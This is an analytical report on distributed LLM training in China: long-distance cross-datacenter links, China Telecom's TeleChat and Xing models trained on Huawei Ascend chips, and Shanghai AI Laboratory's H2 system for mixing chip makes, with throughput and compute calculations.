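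A complete break in the fiber can be more disruptive, since China Telecom found that an interruption of more than 100 milliseconds may seriously slow the training or stop it. Its optical switches therefore move the wavelengths to another route within 50 milliseconds, so the training program can continue after a brief pause. This requires a second route with spare capacity, which makes the link more expensive. If the run stops anyway, it resumes from its last saved state. The company says that Xirang, its platform for managing computing centers, locates such faults in seconds and recovers in minutes.

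### The Long-haul Cross-DC Network

Lei, Xu and colleagues, all from China Telecom and Huawei, published a peer-reviewed account of the 120 km set-up in the journal *Tsinghua Science and Technology* in July 2026. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* describes a 1,024-GPU cluster across two datacenters "120 km apart". This is probably the length of the fiber rather than the distance between the sites, given the loopbacks in China Telecom's announcement. The system, called the Long-haul Cross-DC Network (LCN), changes how the chips add up their gradients, how fast each server sends data, and which packets go first.

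For the addition, LCN uses an optimized form of an algorithm called halving and doubling. Suppose that eight copies of a model, four at each site, must combine their gradients:

1. Each copy pairs up with another at its own site. They divide the gradients in half, and each sends the other the half that it will not keep. Each then adds what it receives to its own half.
2. Each copy pairs up with a different one at its own site and does the same with the half it kept, so it sends a quarter of the full set.
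3. Each copy pairs up with one at the other site and sends an eighth. It now holds the finished sum for an eighth of the parameters.
4. The copies repeat the three exchanges in reverse order, passing on finished sums. The amounts double each time, until every copy has the complete result.

The order in which the copies pair up determines how much data crosses the long link. If they pair with the other site last in the halving phase, four copies each send an eighth of the gradients across the link, and later another eighth on the way back. The total is one full set of gradients in each direction, as calculated above. Pairing across the link first would have sent four full sets. Lei and colleagues say that their version controls the traffic within each datacenter, presumably by keeping the large early exchanges local.

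The algorithm also sends data across the link only twice. A draft report from IEEE, the engineers' association, lists a ring as the other way to perform this operation. In a ring, each copy repeatedly passes a portion of the gradients to its neighbor. Eight copies need 14 rounds, and each round has to wait for data to cross the long link.

LCN adjusts the rate of each server individually, so the network can slow the servers that overload the link without slowing the others. A conventional pause signal stops a whole class of traffic on a port, including flows unrelated to the congestion. The priority mechanism, which Lei and colleagues call Fast Flow Pipeline, lets critical packets overtake less urgent ones.

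Lei and colleagues report that LCN limited the loss from long-distance transmission to 3 percent, a smaller loss than in approaches without such optimizations. That figure is consistent with the "over 95%" that China Telecom announced and better than the "over 90%" of October 2024. They also describe LCN as the first production deployment of cross-datacenter training. Google trained Gemini Ultra across datacenters earlier, so the claim can be true only for longer distances, if at all.

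### Nvidia's 1,000 km test

Nvidia has published a similar test with actual distance between the chips. It trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model on 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The two-site run reached over 96 percent of the throughput of the same number of GPUs in Chicago alone.

| Test | Chips | Model parameters | Distance | Round-trip delay | Relative efficiency |
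|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom | 1,024 | 175 billion | 120 km of fiber, looped | 1.2 ms (calculated) | over 95% |
| China Telecom | 1,024 | 177 billion | 500 km of fiber, looped | 5 ms (calculated) | 97 to 99% |
| Nvidia | 3,072 | 340 billion | 1,000 km between sites | 21 ms (measured) | over 96% |

Light takes only about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fiber and back, so the cable route must have been much longer or the equipment must have added delay. A carrier that calculates delays from distances on a map would underestimate them.

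Nvidia's software uses much the same idea as LCN's addition algorithm. The chips at each site first add up their gradients, so each chip holds the local sum for a portion of the parameters. They then exchange these sums with the other site and share the results locally. The software also splits the long-distance transfer into pieces and sends them while the chips do other work.

Nvidia also reports that its GPUs reached 51 percent of their peak speed at one site and 49 percent across two, so efficiency was good in both cases. China Telecom has published no such figure, so its 97 to 99 percent could describe a fast run or a slow one. Like China Telecom, Nvidia was testing speed rather than producing a new model, since it had already released Nemotron-4 340B in 2024. Nvidia does not give the bandwidth of its link either, which matters for estimating what such a run costs.

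Nvidia sells this as a way around limits on power and space at a single site. Its software is public, and Chinese developers with Nvidia chips could use the same methods. China Telecom's network engineering therefore gives China no particular advantage over American companies in training across sites, though it may help make up for smaller stocks of chips.

### Other Chinese work on long links

Another Chinese test, by contrast, found that delay had become a key factor in the cluster's efficiency. ZTE (2026), a telecom equipment maker, trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 1,024 GPUs at three sites, over 600 km of fiber with sixteen 800-gigabit wavelengths. The gradient calculation helps explain why delay mattered. ZTE's link had four times the capacity of China Telecom's and its model was less than half as large, so a full exchange would take only about 0.09 seconds. One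 3-millisecond journey is still short by comparison, but a step that includes dozens of journeys in sequence would lose as much time to delay as to bandwidth. ZTE also assessed hollow-core fiber, in which light travels through air instead of glass and arrives about a third sooner, and found that it reduced the loss of efficiency.

ZTE and the carrier China Mobile have also built GSE-DCI, a system for linking clusters. Pipeline's *China Mobile and ZTE Jointly Launch Scale-Across Solution* describes its two main techniques. The first is to spread the packets of every data flow over all available paths. Ordinary networks assign each flow to one path, and because training produces a few very large flows, two of them can end up on the same path while another is unused. The second is to send congestion warnings faster than usual and use large buffers to hold the data that arrives in the meantime.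 Each slot in the system's switches takes up to 36 ports of 800 gigabits per second, for a total of 28.8 terabits per second, nine times the capacity of China Telecom's 500 km link. The companies have verified the system on this hardware but have announced no result from training a model. Zhuang and Zhang have since presented the general architecture at an IETF meeting in Vienna (*GSE architecture for AIDC*), which suggests that the companies want other manufacturers to adopt it.

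A smaller experiment definitely used Chinese chips. In *GeoPipe*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications spread 64 Huawei Ascend 910B accelerators over three datacenters, with links totaling 3.2 terabits per second over 120 km. They sent only pipeline traffic between the sites. In the usual pipeline schedule, each stage alternates between a forward pass for one micro-batch and a backward pass for an earlier one. If the gradients for the backward pass arrive late, the stage sits idle, and the delay repeats throughout the step.

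GeoPipe gives the stages before a slow link some extra forward passes at the start, so that they have other work to do while they wait. The delay that it can hide is

hidden delay = extra forward passes × (forward time + backward time) ÷ 2

If a forward pass takes 10 milliseconds and a backward pass takes 20, each extra pass hides 15 milliseconds. Extra passes require more memory, because a chip must store the results of every forward pass until the matching backward pass. GeoPipe therefore searches for the number of extra passes, the micro-batch size and the sequence length that give the shortest step within the available memory. On Llama 2 models with 13 and 72 billion parameters, it cut the share of idle time by up to 78.91 percent and shortened steps by about 9.1 percent compared with the usual schedule on the same divided cluster. This comparison does not measure how close GeoPipe came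 to the speed of a single site. Memory may be a tighter constraint on a larger model.

The same university group then turned to RDMA itself. An RDMA sender may have only a limited amount of unconfirmed data in transit, so on a long link it spends much of its time waiting for confirmations. *MatchRDMA* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the optical equipment near the sender confirm packets early, on behalf of the distant receiver. This alone could flood the other end, so the equipment there estimates how fast it can pass data on, and the sender's side confirms packets only at that rate. In simulations of links up to 1,000 km long, throughput was as much as 20 times that of conventional RDMA, and the receiving end needed up to 62.7 percent less buffer space. Most of the throughput gain comes from early confirmation, which the Japanese carrier NTT had already proposed and which handled distance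 about as well as MatchRDMA in the simulations. MatchRDMA's contribution is to keep the buffers from filling up. *CBA* (2025), another Chinese proposal tested only in simulation, assigns pipeline stages to sites according to the state of the optical network and shortens training steps by up to 31.25 percent.

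## China Telecom's TeleChat models on Huawei chips

While China Telecom's network engineers tested training over long-distance links, its AI researchers separately trained a family of language models, TeleChat, on Huawei chips. The TeleChat technical reports describe training inside one cluster at a time, on one make of chip, and mention no link between cities. They are therefore evidence of what a Chinese company can train on domestic chips, but not of its ability to pool distant or mixed ones.

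### TeleChat2

China Telecom trained the first TeleChat on 640 Nvidia A100s. It moved to Huawei's Ascend chips for the next generation, and in 2024 it announced TeleChat2-115B, with 115 billion parameters, and another model with a trillion. Headlines focused on the larger model, as in Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips*. But *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, July 2025) covers models with 35 and 115 billion parameters and gives no results for a trillion-parameter one.

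The training ran at the Shanghai computing center of CTYun, China Telecom's cloud business, on up to 8,000 chips in an Atlas 900 A2 cluster, a Huawei system built around the Ascend 910B. This was a large allocation for the time. Silicon UK reported that ByteDance had ordered more than 100,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and had received fewer than 30,000 by July. Fast Huawei links join the eight chips in each server, and 200-gigabit Ethernet connects chips in different servers. Two layers of switches carry the Ethernet traffic at full bandwidth, whereas the 500 km run cut the bandwidth to one thirty-second.

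Wang and colleagues report how much of the chips' peak speed they achieved with text sequences of 8,000 tokens. The fourth column here is a calculation from their settings:

| Chips | Copies of the model | Sequences per copy and step | Pipeline idle time | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 16 | 30% | 36.3% |
| 4,096 | 64 | 8 | 30% | 33.8% |
| 6,144 | 96 | 8 | 23% | 34.1% |

Keeping the share nearly constant took some work, because a larger cluster tends to starve its pipelines. Training on too much text per step can make a model learn worse, so the team kept each early step to between 4 and 8 million tokens. As they added copies of the model, each copy received fewer sequences, and its eight pipeline stages spent more time waiting for work at the beginning and end of the step. If every micro-batch is one sequence, the idle share is

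idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (pieces × micro-batches + stages − 1)

where "pieces" is the number of separate groups of layers on each stage. With one piece and eight micro-batches it would be 7 ÷ 15, or 47 percent. The team therefore gave each stage two or three smaller groups of layers from different parts of the model, which lets the pipeline fill sooner. With three pieces, the idle share falls to 7 ÷ 31, or 23 percent. The price is that every micro-batch passes through all the stages three times. That is cheap within a building, but would triple the pipeline traffic between cities.

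### How large the run was

TeleChat2-115B uses all its parameters for every token, and its pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text, covered 10 trillion tokens:

6 × 115 × 10⁹ × 10 × 10¹² = 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Huawei has never published the 910B's peak speed. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) gives third-party estimates of 376 and 400 trillion operations per second. At 34.1 percent of those speeds, 6,144 chips do about as much work as 2,000 H200s, and the pretraining would take 95 to 101 days. The team probably used 6,144 chips for most of it, since only that set-up in the report matches the stated 6 million tokens per step. The training run was large but well short of the largest of 2024, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than five times as much.

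A three-month run depends on reliability as well as speed. The most common identified faults were in optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light (36 cases), and in the chips' high-bandwidth memory (33). After improvements to inspection and recovery, core hardware ran for an average of four days between failures, and the longest uninterrupted session lasted 288 hours. Wang and colleagues report that engineers still struggled to interpret error codes and to find which machine had caused a fault.

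The finished models were competitive with those released half a year or more earlier. TeleChat2.5 and T1 are later versions of TeleChat2 with further training, and T1 works through long chains of reasoning before it answers. The tests in the table cover mathematics (MATH500), Chinese-language tasks (AlignBench), following precise instructions (IFEval) and calling software tools (BFCL):

| Model | MATH500 | AlignBench | IFEval | BFCL |
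|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1-115B | 94.0 | 8.22 | 80.15 | 83.39 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 90.0 | 7.91 | 79.07 | not given |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.2 | 8.43 | 83.70 | 88.68 |
| TeleChat2.5-115B | 87.0 | 7.94 | 80.93 | 83.39 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o (November 2024) | 75.0 | 7.49 | 80.18 | 78.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.2 | 8.06 | 86.10 | 77.66 |

China Telecom's models beat OpenAI's on every test where both had scores, and lost to DeepSeek's on all but one. The smaller T1-35B also lost all four tests to Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3-32B. A lack of computing power does not explain the gap with DeepSeek, because training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens), half of what TeleChat2-115B used.

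### TeleChat3 and the problem of trusting the arithmetic

China Telecom then switched to mixture-of-experts models. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a joint report with Huawei, describes versions with 105, 438 and 1,119 billion parameters. The largest was trained on 8,192 Ascend devices. The report is about engineering and omits token counts, benchmark results and the share of the chips' peak speed that training reached.

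China Telecom trained the smallest version, which has 4.7 billion active parameters, on 15 trillion tokens using 910B chips in Lingang, a district of Shanghai, according to RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware*. A post by MindSpore, the Huawei software framework used for the training, also gives a figure of over 15 trillion tokens. These figures imply 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, about a sixteenth of what TeleChat2-115B took, although the smaller model has nearly as many total parameters.

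The trillion-parameter version has roughly 35 billion active parameters, estimated from its published dimensions. Each token passes through nine experts in each of 61 layers, which accounts for about 26 billion, and the rest of the model adds perhaps 9 billion. At that size, training on each trillion tokens takes 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or a little over two days on 8,192 chips at TeleChat2's speed. Training "a trillion-parameter model on 8192 devices" could therefore have taken a few days or several weeks, depending on the number of training tokens. In January 2026, KrASIA's *China Telecom trains AI models on Huawei chips* described the TeleChat3 models as still behind the leading American ones on key benchmarks.

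What the report does explain well is how a developer comes to trust an unfamiliar chip. Small differences in results between makes of chip are normal, but a bug in new software also produces differences, and a developer has to distinguish the two before committing months of computing. Liu and colleagues first test each basic operation by itself:

1. They compute it on an ordinary CPU, usually at higher precision, and treat the answer as correct.
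2. They compare the Ascend result with this answer, and accept a larger error the more additions the operation involves. For 16-bit numbers the suggested tolerance is 0.004 below 2,000 additions and 0.2 at 200,000.
3. They look for extreme inputs. In one case an operation divided by a tiny number, which magnified a harmless rounding error until the result failed the test.

They then compare whole training runs on Ascend and on other hardware, using the same data, settings and starting weights. They begin with a tiny model on a single device and add parallelism, devices and size until the results diverge, then trace the intermediate values to find where. In a check before one run on thousands of devices, the first predictions matched on both platforms, but the models diverged after the backward pass. The cause was one framework's inconsistent use of weight decay, which slightly shrinks the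 parameters at every step. After the engineers fixed this, the two runs no longer diverged.

These tests compare separate runs. In mixed-chip training, differences between makes of chip affect the same model at every step, so a chip that passes the tests could still cause problems.

### Keeping the chips busy

Mixture-of-experts models put more strain on the network than TeleChat2 did, because each token must be sent to the chips that hold its experts. In the obvious method, every chip exchanges data directly with every other, which often sends the same data to one server several times. In TeleChat3, each server first collects data from the other servers over Ethernet, then discards what its own experts do not need and distributes the rest over its fast internal links. With experts spread over 16 devices, this raised throughput by about 15 percent.

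The engineers also divided each batch into several streams, so the chips could compute on one while another waited for data. Ethernet and the internal links are separate networks, so both could carry traffic at once. This cut the experts' share of all communication time from 30 to 5 percent. A similar overlap in the pipeline and the interleaving of layers used in TeleChat2 together made training about 10 percent faster.

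Developers with Nvidia chips also use techniques like these, but the largest single gain came from fixing a problem specific to Ascend. The chip lowers its clock speed to save power when its operations are very short. A mixture-of-experts model performs many short operations as it sends tokens to experts and collects the results, so the chips slowed down during training. A firmware change raised throughput by 25 to 30 percent on 4,096 devices. Huawei's engineers worked directly on the project, and a customer without such help might have found this fault much harder to identify or repair.

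### Xing 4

*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), by China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab with Huawei and the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, describes TeleChat's successor, a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The lab reports pretraining it on 8,192 of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C chips in a single production cluster, but does not give the cluster's location. China Telecom released the model in late November 2026 as Xing4.1-Preview, after a 29-billion-parameter version in September.

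The lab chose the number and width of the model's layers to suit the chip. An Ascend processor has one unit for multiplying matrices and another for simpler element-by-element work (*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, 2026). The 910C's matrix unit is strong, but its other unit and memory are comparatively weak. A model with fewer, wider layers spends more of its time multiplying matrices. In training tests, a version with 45 layers was about 10 percent faster than one with 60 layers and a similar number of parameters.

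Xing 4 also abandons pipeline parallelism. Huawei groups the chips into "SuperPoDs", and chips in the same SuperPoD exchange data very quickly. The chips in each SuperPoD divide one copy of the model among them, and each chip fetches the parts of a layer it is missing just before computing that layer. Only gradients travel between SuperPoDs. On 1,024 chips, with sequences of 262,144 tokens, this change cut the time per step from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds, and two further software changes cut it to 24.5 seconds.

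Over a long link, this layout would lose much more efficiency than the dense model in China Telecom's 500 km run, even though the frequent traffic stays inside each group and only gradients pass between groups. Exchanging gradients for all 285 billion parameters would take 1.4 seconds on that link, but each token needs computation for only 17 billion. With the same batch and A800-class chips as in the earlier example, computing a step would therefore take 3.3 seconds instead of 35. If the chips waited for the exchange, relative efficiency would be about 70 percent, compared with 97 percent for the dense model. Larger batches or overlapping the exchange with computation would help, but a result from a dense model cannot be assumed to hold for the mixture-of-experts models that Chinese developers now mostly train.

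*TeleChat to Xing4* gives no token count. Training on each trillion tokens would take about 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, excluding the extra compute for very long texts, so even 30 trillion tokens would take less than half of TeleChat2-115B's training compute. China Telecom's newer models are better designed and use better chips, but there is no evidence yet that the company has completed a larger training run than the one it announced in 2024.

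Its results have still improved. SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, ranked Xing4.1-Preview joint third for agent tasks in November 2026, 0.4 points behind the leader, and third for coding, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). The team also said in a livestream that the 910C at first reached 60 percent of the efficiency of Nvidia chips with equal computing power, and that tuning raised this to 93 percent. The figure is hard to use because neither the Nvidia chip nor the workload used in the comparison is known.

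The team is now training a trillion-parameter version and has again had trouble with numerical accuracy. The larger model predicted its training text better than the 285-billion-parameter one but did worse in tests. 量子位 reports that the engineers traced this to small differences between the calculations used to train the model and those used to run it, which had not harmed the smaller model, and removed the differences layer by layer.

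China Telecom's chairman said on 4 December that the company had six domestic clusters of the 10,000-chip class, according to IT之家's *中国电信柯瑞文* (2026). None of the reports on TeleChat or Xing describes a training run across two of them.

### Other models trained on Chinese chips

As of June 2026, no top Chinese model was known to have been pretrained on domestic chips, according to *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026). Companies used these chips widely for inference, the running of finished models, and were starting to move training onto them. Post-training, which teaches the finished base model to follow instructions and solve problems, normally takes much less computing than pretraining, so "trained on domestic chips" can describe very different achievements.

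| Model | Developer | Phase on Chinese chips | Chips reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat2-115B | China Telecom | Pretraining and post-training | Up to 8,000 Ascend 910B |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | Pretraining and post-training | 8,192 Ascend 910C |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | Training, phases not specified | 50,000, make not given |
| Seed-OSS | ByteDance | Pretraining | Not given |
| GLM-Image | Zhipu AI | All training | Ascend, number not given |
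| ERNIE 5.1 | Baidu | Training of one version | Kunlun, number not given |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Post-training by a Huawei-led team | At least 1,000 Ascend 910C |

LongCat-2.0 is the most relevant model for scale. Meituan, a food-delivery company, finished training it in June on 50,000 connected domestic accelerators, six times as many as China Telecom used for Xing 4, according to iNews24's *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (2026), which cites Global Times. The article does not give the number of sites or the training compute. ByteDance has disclosed even less. It says it completed pretraining its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips and will build on the experience for larger runs, according to 吕's *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度* (2026).

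DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is the largest model in the table but involved a much smaller task. A Huawei-led team further trained the existing model, adjusting all its parameters, according to the Shenzhen government's account in James (2026), *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. This is harder than adjusting a small subset of parameters because the chips must hold gradients for the whole model, but it does not show that Ascend chips could have pretrained it. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, described Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference but still struggling with training.

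Some widely reported cases involve only inference. CGTN's *DeepSeek unveils new AI model adapted for Huawei chips* (2026) reported that DeepSeek released V4 in April with support for Ascend chips. This support was for running the model. MiniMax, a Chinese startup, has also adapted its new M4 model to run on chips from Huawei and Alibaba's chip subsidiary. iNews24 reports that MiniMax's founder still called the shortage of computing power the greatest constraint on developing M4.

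## Shanghai AI Laboratory's mixed-chip system

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, has tried to combine several makes of chip in a single training run, whereas China Telecom trained its TeleChat models on one make at a time. The laboratory's system, H2 ("HyperHetero"), appeared in May 2025 and ran on mixtures of up to 2,432 chips, far more than HETHUB used a year earlier. H2 has four parts: a common programming interface (DiTorch), a library for moving data between chips (DiComm), a method for dividing a model unevenly (HeteroPP) and a program that searches for the best division (HeteroAuto).

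### Why unlike chips resist joint training

Chipmakers supply their chips with the software that runs them. Most developers write their training programs in PyTorch, a free framework first built for Nvidia's chips, and other chipmakers offer adapted versions of it. But the same command can behave differently in two adapted versions, or may be missing from one. HETHUB's developers found that the chipmakers' communication libraries are also incompatible.

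Chips from different makers add numbers in different orders, which affects the results because computers round after each addition. In one common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Chips usually add at higher precision, which makes the differences much smaller, but a training run repeats these sums an enormous number of times.

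The hardware is also harder to balance than a mixture of old and new Nvidia chips. *MemX* (Meng, Sun and Zhu, 2026) points out that Nvidia's T4, V100 and A100 all have about 4 trillion operations per second for each gigabyte of memory, so a chip that is twice as fast can hold about twice as many layers. Of the two chips from H2's tests described earlier, the faster has 16 trillion per gigabyte and the slower has fewer than 2. The faster chip should do most of the work but can store only a quarter of the data.

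### DiTorch and the accuracy test

DiTorch gives all the chips one version of PyTorch. One layer handles tasks such as reserving memory and starting computations. Another defines more than 300 mathematical operations and passes each to the chip maker's own code. If a chip maker already has a good PyTorch adapter, DiTorch uses that for the first layer. A developer has to add only one line to an existing training program.

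DiTorch also includes tools for checking accuracy, first for single operations and then for whole models. Tang and colleagues used them on four kinds of chip, which they call A, B, C and D without naming the makers. They trained a model with 20 billion parameters for 300 steps on each kind and on Nvidia A100s, using the same data. At every step they compared the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. The average difference from the A100 was 0.39 percent for chip A, 0.48 percent for B, 0.58 percent for C and 1.22 percent for D. All four were below the team's limit of 1.5 percent.

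This test would catch a serious bug, but it is weak evidence about a full training run. At 4 million tokens per step, training on a trillion tokens takes 250,000 steps, so 300 steps are about 0.1 percent of the run. Errors that build up slowly would hardly have appeared by then, and neither would the sudden jumps in loss that sometimes disrupt long runs. The average also does not show whether the loss was above or below the A100's, so it cannot distinguish harmless noise from a model that is learning slightly worse. The team did not train a model to completion, so it had no finished model to test on tasks.

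More importantly, the test trained on each chip separately, so it did not measure how a model learns when its layers run on different kinds of chip. H2's design somewhat reduces the risk that differences between chips will harm training, because all copies of a given layer run on the same kind of chip, so the gradients they combine come from the same arithmetic. But each layer's results still pass through all the later layers, so an inaccurate chip in one part of the pipeline can affect the training of the whole model.

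### DiComm

DiComm moves data between chips of different makes. Like HETHUB, it offers a slower route through the servers' CPUs and a direct one. For the direct route, each chip registers part of its memory with the driver of a network card. The two sides exchange the addresses and access keys of these areas, and the network cards then copy the data directly by RDMA. On average, this cut the delay to about a tenth of the CPU route's, with improvements ranging from 1.8 to 16 times depending on message size.

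The choice of network card also affects how fast chips exchange data. A server often has several cards, and each chip has a shorter internal path to some than to others. When eight chips of type A sent data to eight of type B at the same time, using the closest cards raised the speed from 5.5 to 9.6 gigabytes per second per chip.

These gains shrink in real training because the chips can compute while data is in transit. In a run on 1,408 chips, switching from the direct route to the CPU route made each step 10 percent longer. Dividing the model evenly instead of unevenly made each step 26 percent longer, so the division of work mattered more than the speed of the connection.

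### HeteroPP and a small example

Like HETHUB, HeteroPP uses pipeline parallelism to combine different kinds of chip, with only one kind in each pipeline stage. Tensor and data parallelism run only between chips of the same make and use that maker's communication library.

HeteroPP can vary how many layers a stage has, how many chips share it, and whether those chips use recomputation. With recomputation, a chip discards most of the intermediate results it would normally store for the backward pass and recalculates them later. This saves a lot of memory but adds a second forward pass, or about a third more computation.

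HeteroPP also puts the chips with the most memory first, because earlier stages have to store more. The first stage starts on several micro-batches before the gradients for the first one return, and it has to store results for all of them. The last stage can begin the backward pass for a micro-batch as soon as it finishes the forward pass, so it stores results for only one.

Suppose a model has 32 layers and its pipeline has two stages, one on a fast chip with 32 gigabytes of memory and one on a slow chip with 96. The fast chip takes 1 millisecond per layer for the forward and backward passes together, and the slow one takes 3. Each layer needs 1.5 gigabytes for its parameters and related data, plus 0.5 gigabytes for the results of each micro-batch in progress. The first stage has two micro-batches in progress and the second has one.

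| Division | Layers on fast chip | Layers on slow chip | Memory needed on fast chip | Time of slowest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to speed, slow chip first | 24 | 8 | 48 GB (does not fit) | 24 ms, if it fit |
| Fast chip first | 12 | 20 | 30 GB | 60 ms |
| Slow chip first | 16 | 16 | 32 GB | 48 ms |
| Slow chip first, fast chip recomputes | 21 | 11 | 31.5 GB | 33 ms |

The ideal division would keep both chips equally busy, but the fast chip does not have enough memory. Putting the slow chip first lets the fast one take four more layers, and recomputation frees enough memory for another five. Recomputation raises the fast chip's time to 1.33 milliseconds per layer, but the pipeline still speeds up by nearly half. The fast chip could not train this model alone even with recomputation, since 32 layers would need 48 gigabytes. The slow chip could train it alone but would take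 96 milliseconds.

Meng and colleagues ran into the same problem on real hardware. They paired a chip that performs about 300 trillion operations per second and has 32 gigabytes of memory with one that performs about 256 trillion and has 64 gigabytes. These figures match the ones they list for Biren's BR104P and Huawei's Ascend 910B. Based on measured speeds, the first chip should have taken 21 of the model's 32 layers, but it ran out of memory. When they divided the layers by memory instead, giving 8 to the first chip and 24 to the second, the pair trained at 55 trillion operations per second. The chips had reached 70 and 86 trillion when each ran only its own share of the layers, so the pair was slower than either chip alone.

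### HeteroAuto

Like HETHUB, HeteroAuto times the model's layers on each kind of chip, records how much memory they need, and predicts the speed of possible divisions instead of trying them out. Its search has four steps:

1. It picks a number of copies of the model for data parallelism.
2. For each kind of chip, it picks how many chips share a layer by tensor parallelism. This must be a power of two, and normally no more than fit in one server. The number of pipeline stages for that kind follows from the number of chips.
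3. It distributes the layers so that the stages take about the same time, and adjusts the result until every stage fits in memory.
4. It estimates the time per training step and keeps the fastest division.

The estimate is the largest value, over all stages, of

step time = micro-batches × time on this stage + update time + α × time on all other stages

The stage times are for one micro-batch, and the update time is the time taken to change the parameters at the end of the step. The last term is the idle time while the pipeline fills and empties. The factor α is 1 for the usual pipeline schedule and 0 for schedules that remove the idle time. With 64 micro-batches and no update time, the last division in the table would take 64 × 33 + 28 = 2,140 milliseconds per step, and the division into 16 and 16 layers would take 3,088 milliseconds.

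A second round of the search splits large groups of identical chips into smaller groups, which may then have different settings. The longest search that Tang and colleagues report, for 1,408 chips, took 12 seconds on one CPU core. They cite a search time of 10 minutes for Metis, an earlier system, with 64 chips of two kinds.

### How a mixture can beat the sum of its parts

For the speed test, the team used a model with 100 billion parameters and 96 layers. They first trained it on 256 chips of each kind separately, with 2 million tokens per step:

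| Chip | Memory | Peak speed compared with an A100 | How it saved memory | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 GB | 0.5 to 1 times | not needed | 136.9 |
| B | 64 GB | 0.5 to 1 times | recomputation | 143.7 |
| C | 32 GB | under 0.5 times | recomputation | 46.2 |
| D | 32 GB | 1.5 to 2 times | moving data to CPU memory | 99.5 |

The baseline for a mixed run is the sum of these speeds, each multiplied by the number of chips of that kind. H2's results compared with this baseline were:

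| Mixture | Tokens per step | Speed relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 768 chips: A, B and C | 2 million | 89.56% |
| 768 chips: A, B and C | 6 million | 109.03% |
| 1,024 chips: A, B, C and D | 2 million | 77.45% |
| 1,024 chips: A, B, C and D | 8 million | 104.29% |
| 1,408 or 2,432 chips: A and B | 4 or 8 million | up to 116.37% |

The paper's abstract gives only the best result, a gain of 16.37 percent. That figure must come from one of the simpler mixtures of A and B, because the mixture of four kinds of chip gained 4.29 percent at most.

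A result above 100 percent is possible because a shortage of memory slowed most of the chips more in the separate runs than in the mixture. The clearest case is chip D, which spent much of its separate run waiting for data from CPU memory. It processed 99.5 tokens per second. Training a model of this size takes about 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so chip D performed about 60 trillion operations per second, only 12 percent of its peak.

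A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the gain from mixing A and B. Alone, B has to use recomputation, which adds about a third more work. In the mixture, A takes the early stages and B takes the later ones, where it no longer has to recompute. If all 1,024 B chips in the smaller mixture became a third faster and nothing else changed, the total would be about 25 percent above the baseline. The measured gain of up to 16 percent is well within this limit. Adding memory to chip B would give much the same benefit without mixing.

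The results in the table also depend on the amount of text per step. With 2 million tokens per step, both mixtures were slower than their baselines, probably mainly because of pipeline idle time. Two million tokens are about 512 sequences. If the 768 chips held eight copies of the model, each in a 24-stage pipeline, each copy would process 64 sequences per step, and each stage would be idle for 23 ÷ (64 + 23), or 26 percent, of the time. With 6 million tokens, the idle share would be 11 percent. Speed at the smaller batch would then be 0.736 ÷ 0.893, or about 82 percent, of speed at the larger one, which matches the ratio between the two measured results.

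Developers cannot always avoid this loss by using more text per step, because too large a batch can harm learning. At 2 million tokens per step, adding 256 D chips to the mixture of A, B and C increased the number of chips by a third but made training only 13 percent faster. Adding spare chips of another make may therefore do little to speed up a run whose batch size is fixed.

The mixture of four kinds of chips was slow in absolute terms. At its best it processed about 114,000 tokens per second, roughly as many as 170 H200s running at 40 percent of their peak. At that rate, training the 100-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take 102 days.

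### Improvements in 2026

Because H2 keeps data parallelism within one make of chip, every copy of the model must be spread over all the makes. An alternative is to give each make its own copy, but then chips of different makes have to add their gradients together, and there is no common way to program an addition on all of them. *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses each maker's own library instead. When data arrives from another make of chip, HetCCL places it on a neighbor of the chip that holds the matching local data. It then calls the maker's library to add the two, as the library would for any local data. The data stays in the chips' memory, and the CPUs only direct the transfers.

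HetCCL performed these sums at up to 71 percent of the speed that the slower make of chip achieved alone. In training tests, it shortened steps by 9.1 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters and 16.9 percent for one with 8 billion, compared with copying data through the CPUs. The largest test used eight servers, half with Nvidia A800s and half with chips of another make. Doubling the number of servers from four to eight increased throughput by at most 51 percent, which means that much of the added capacity was lost even at this small scale.

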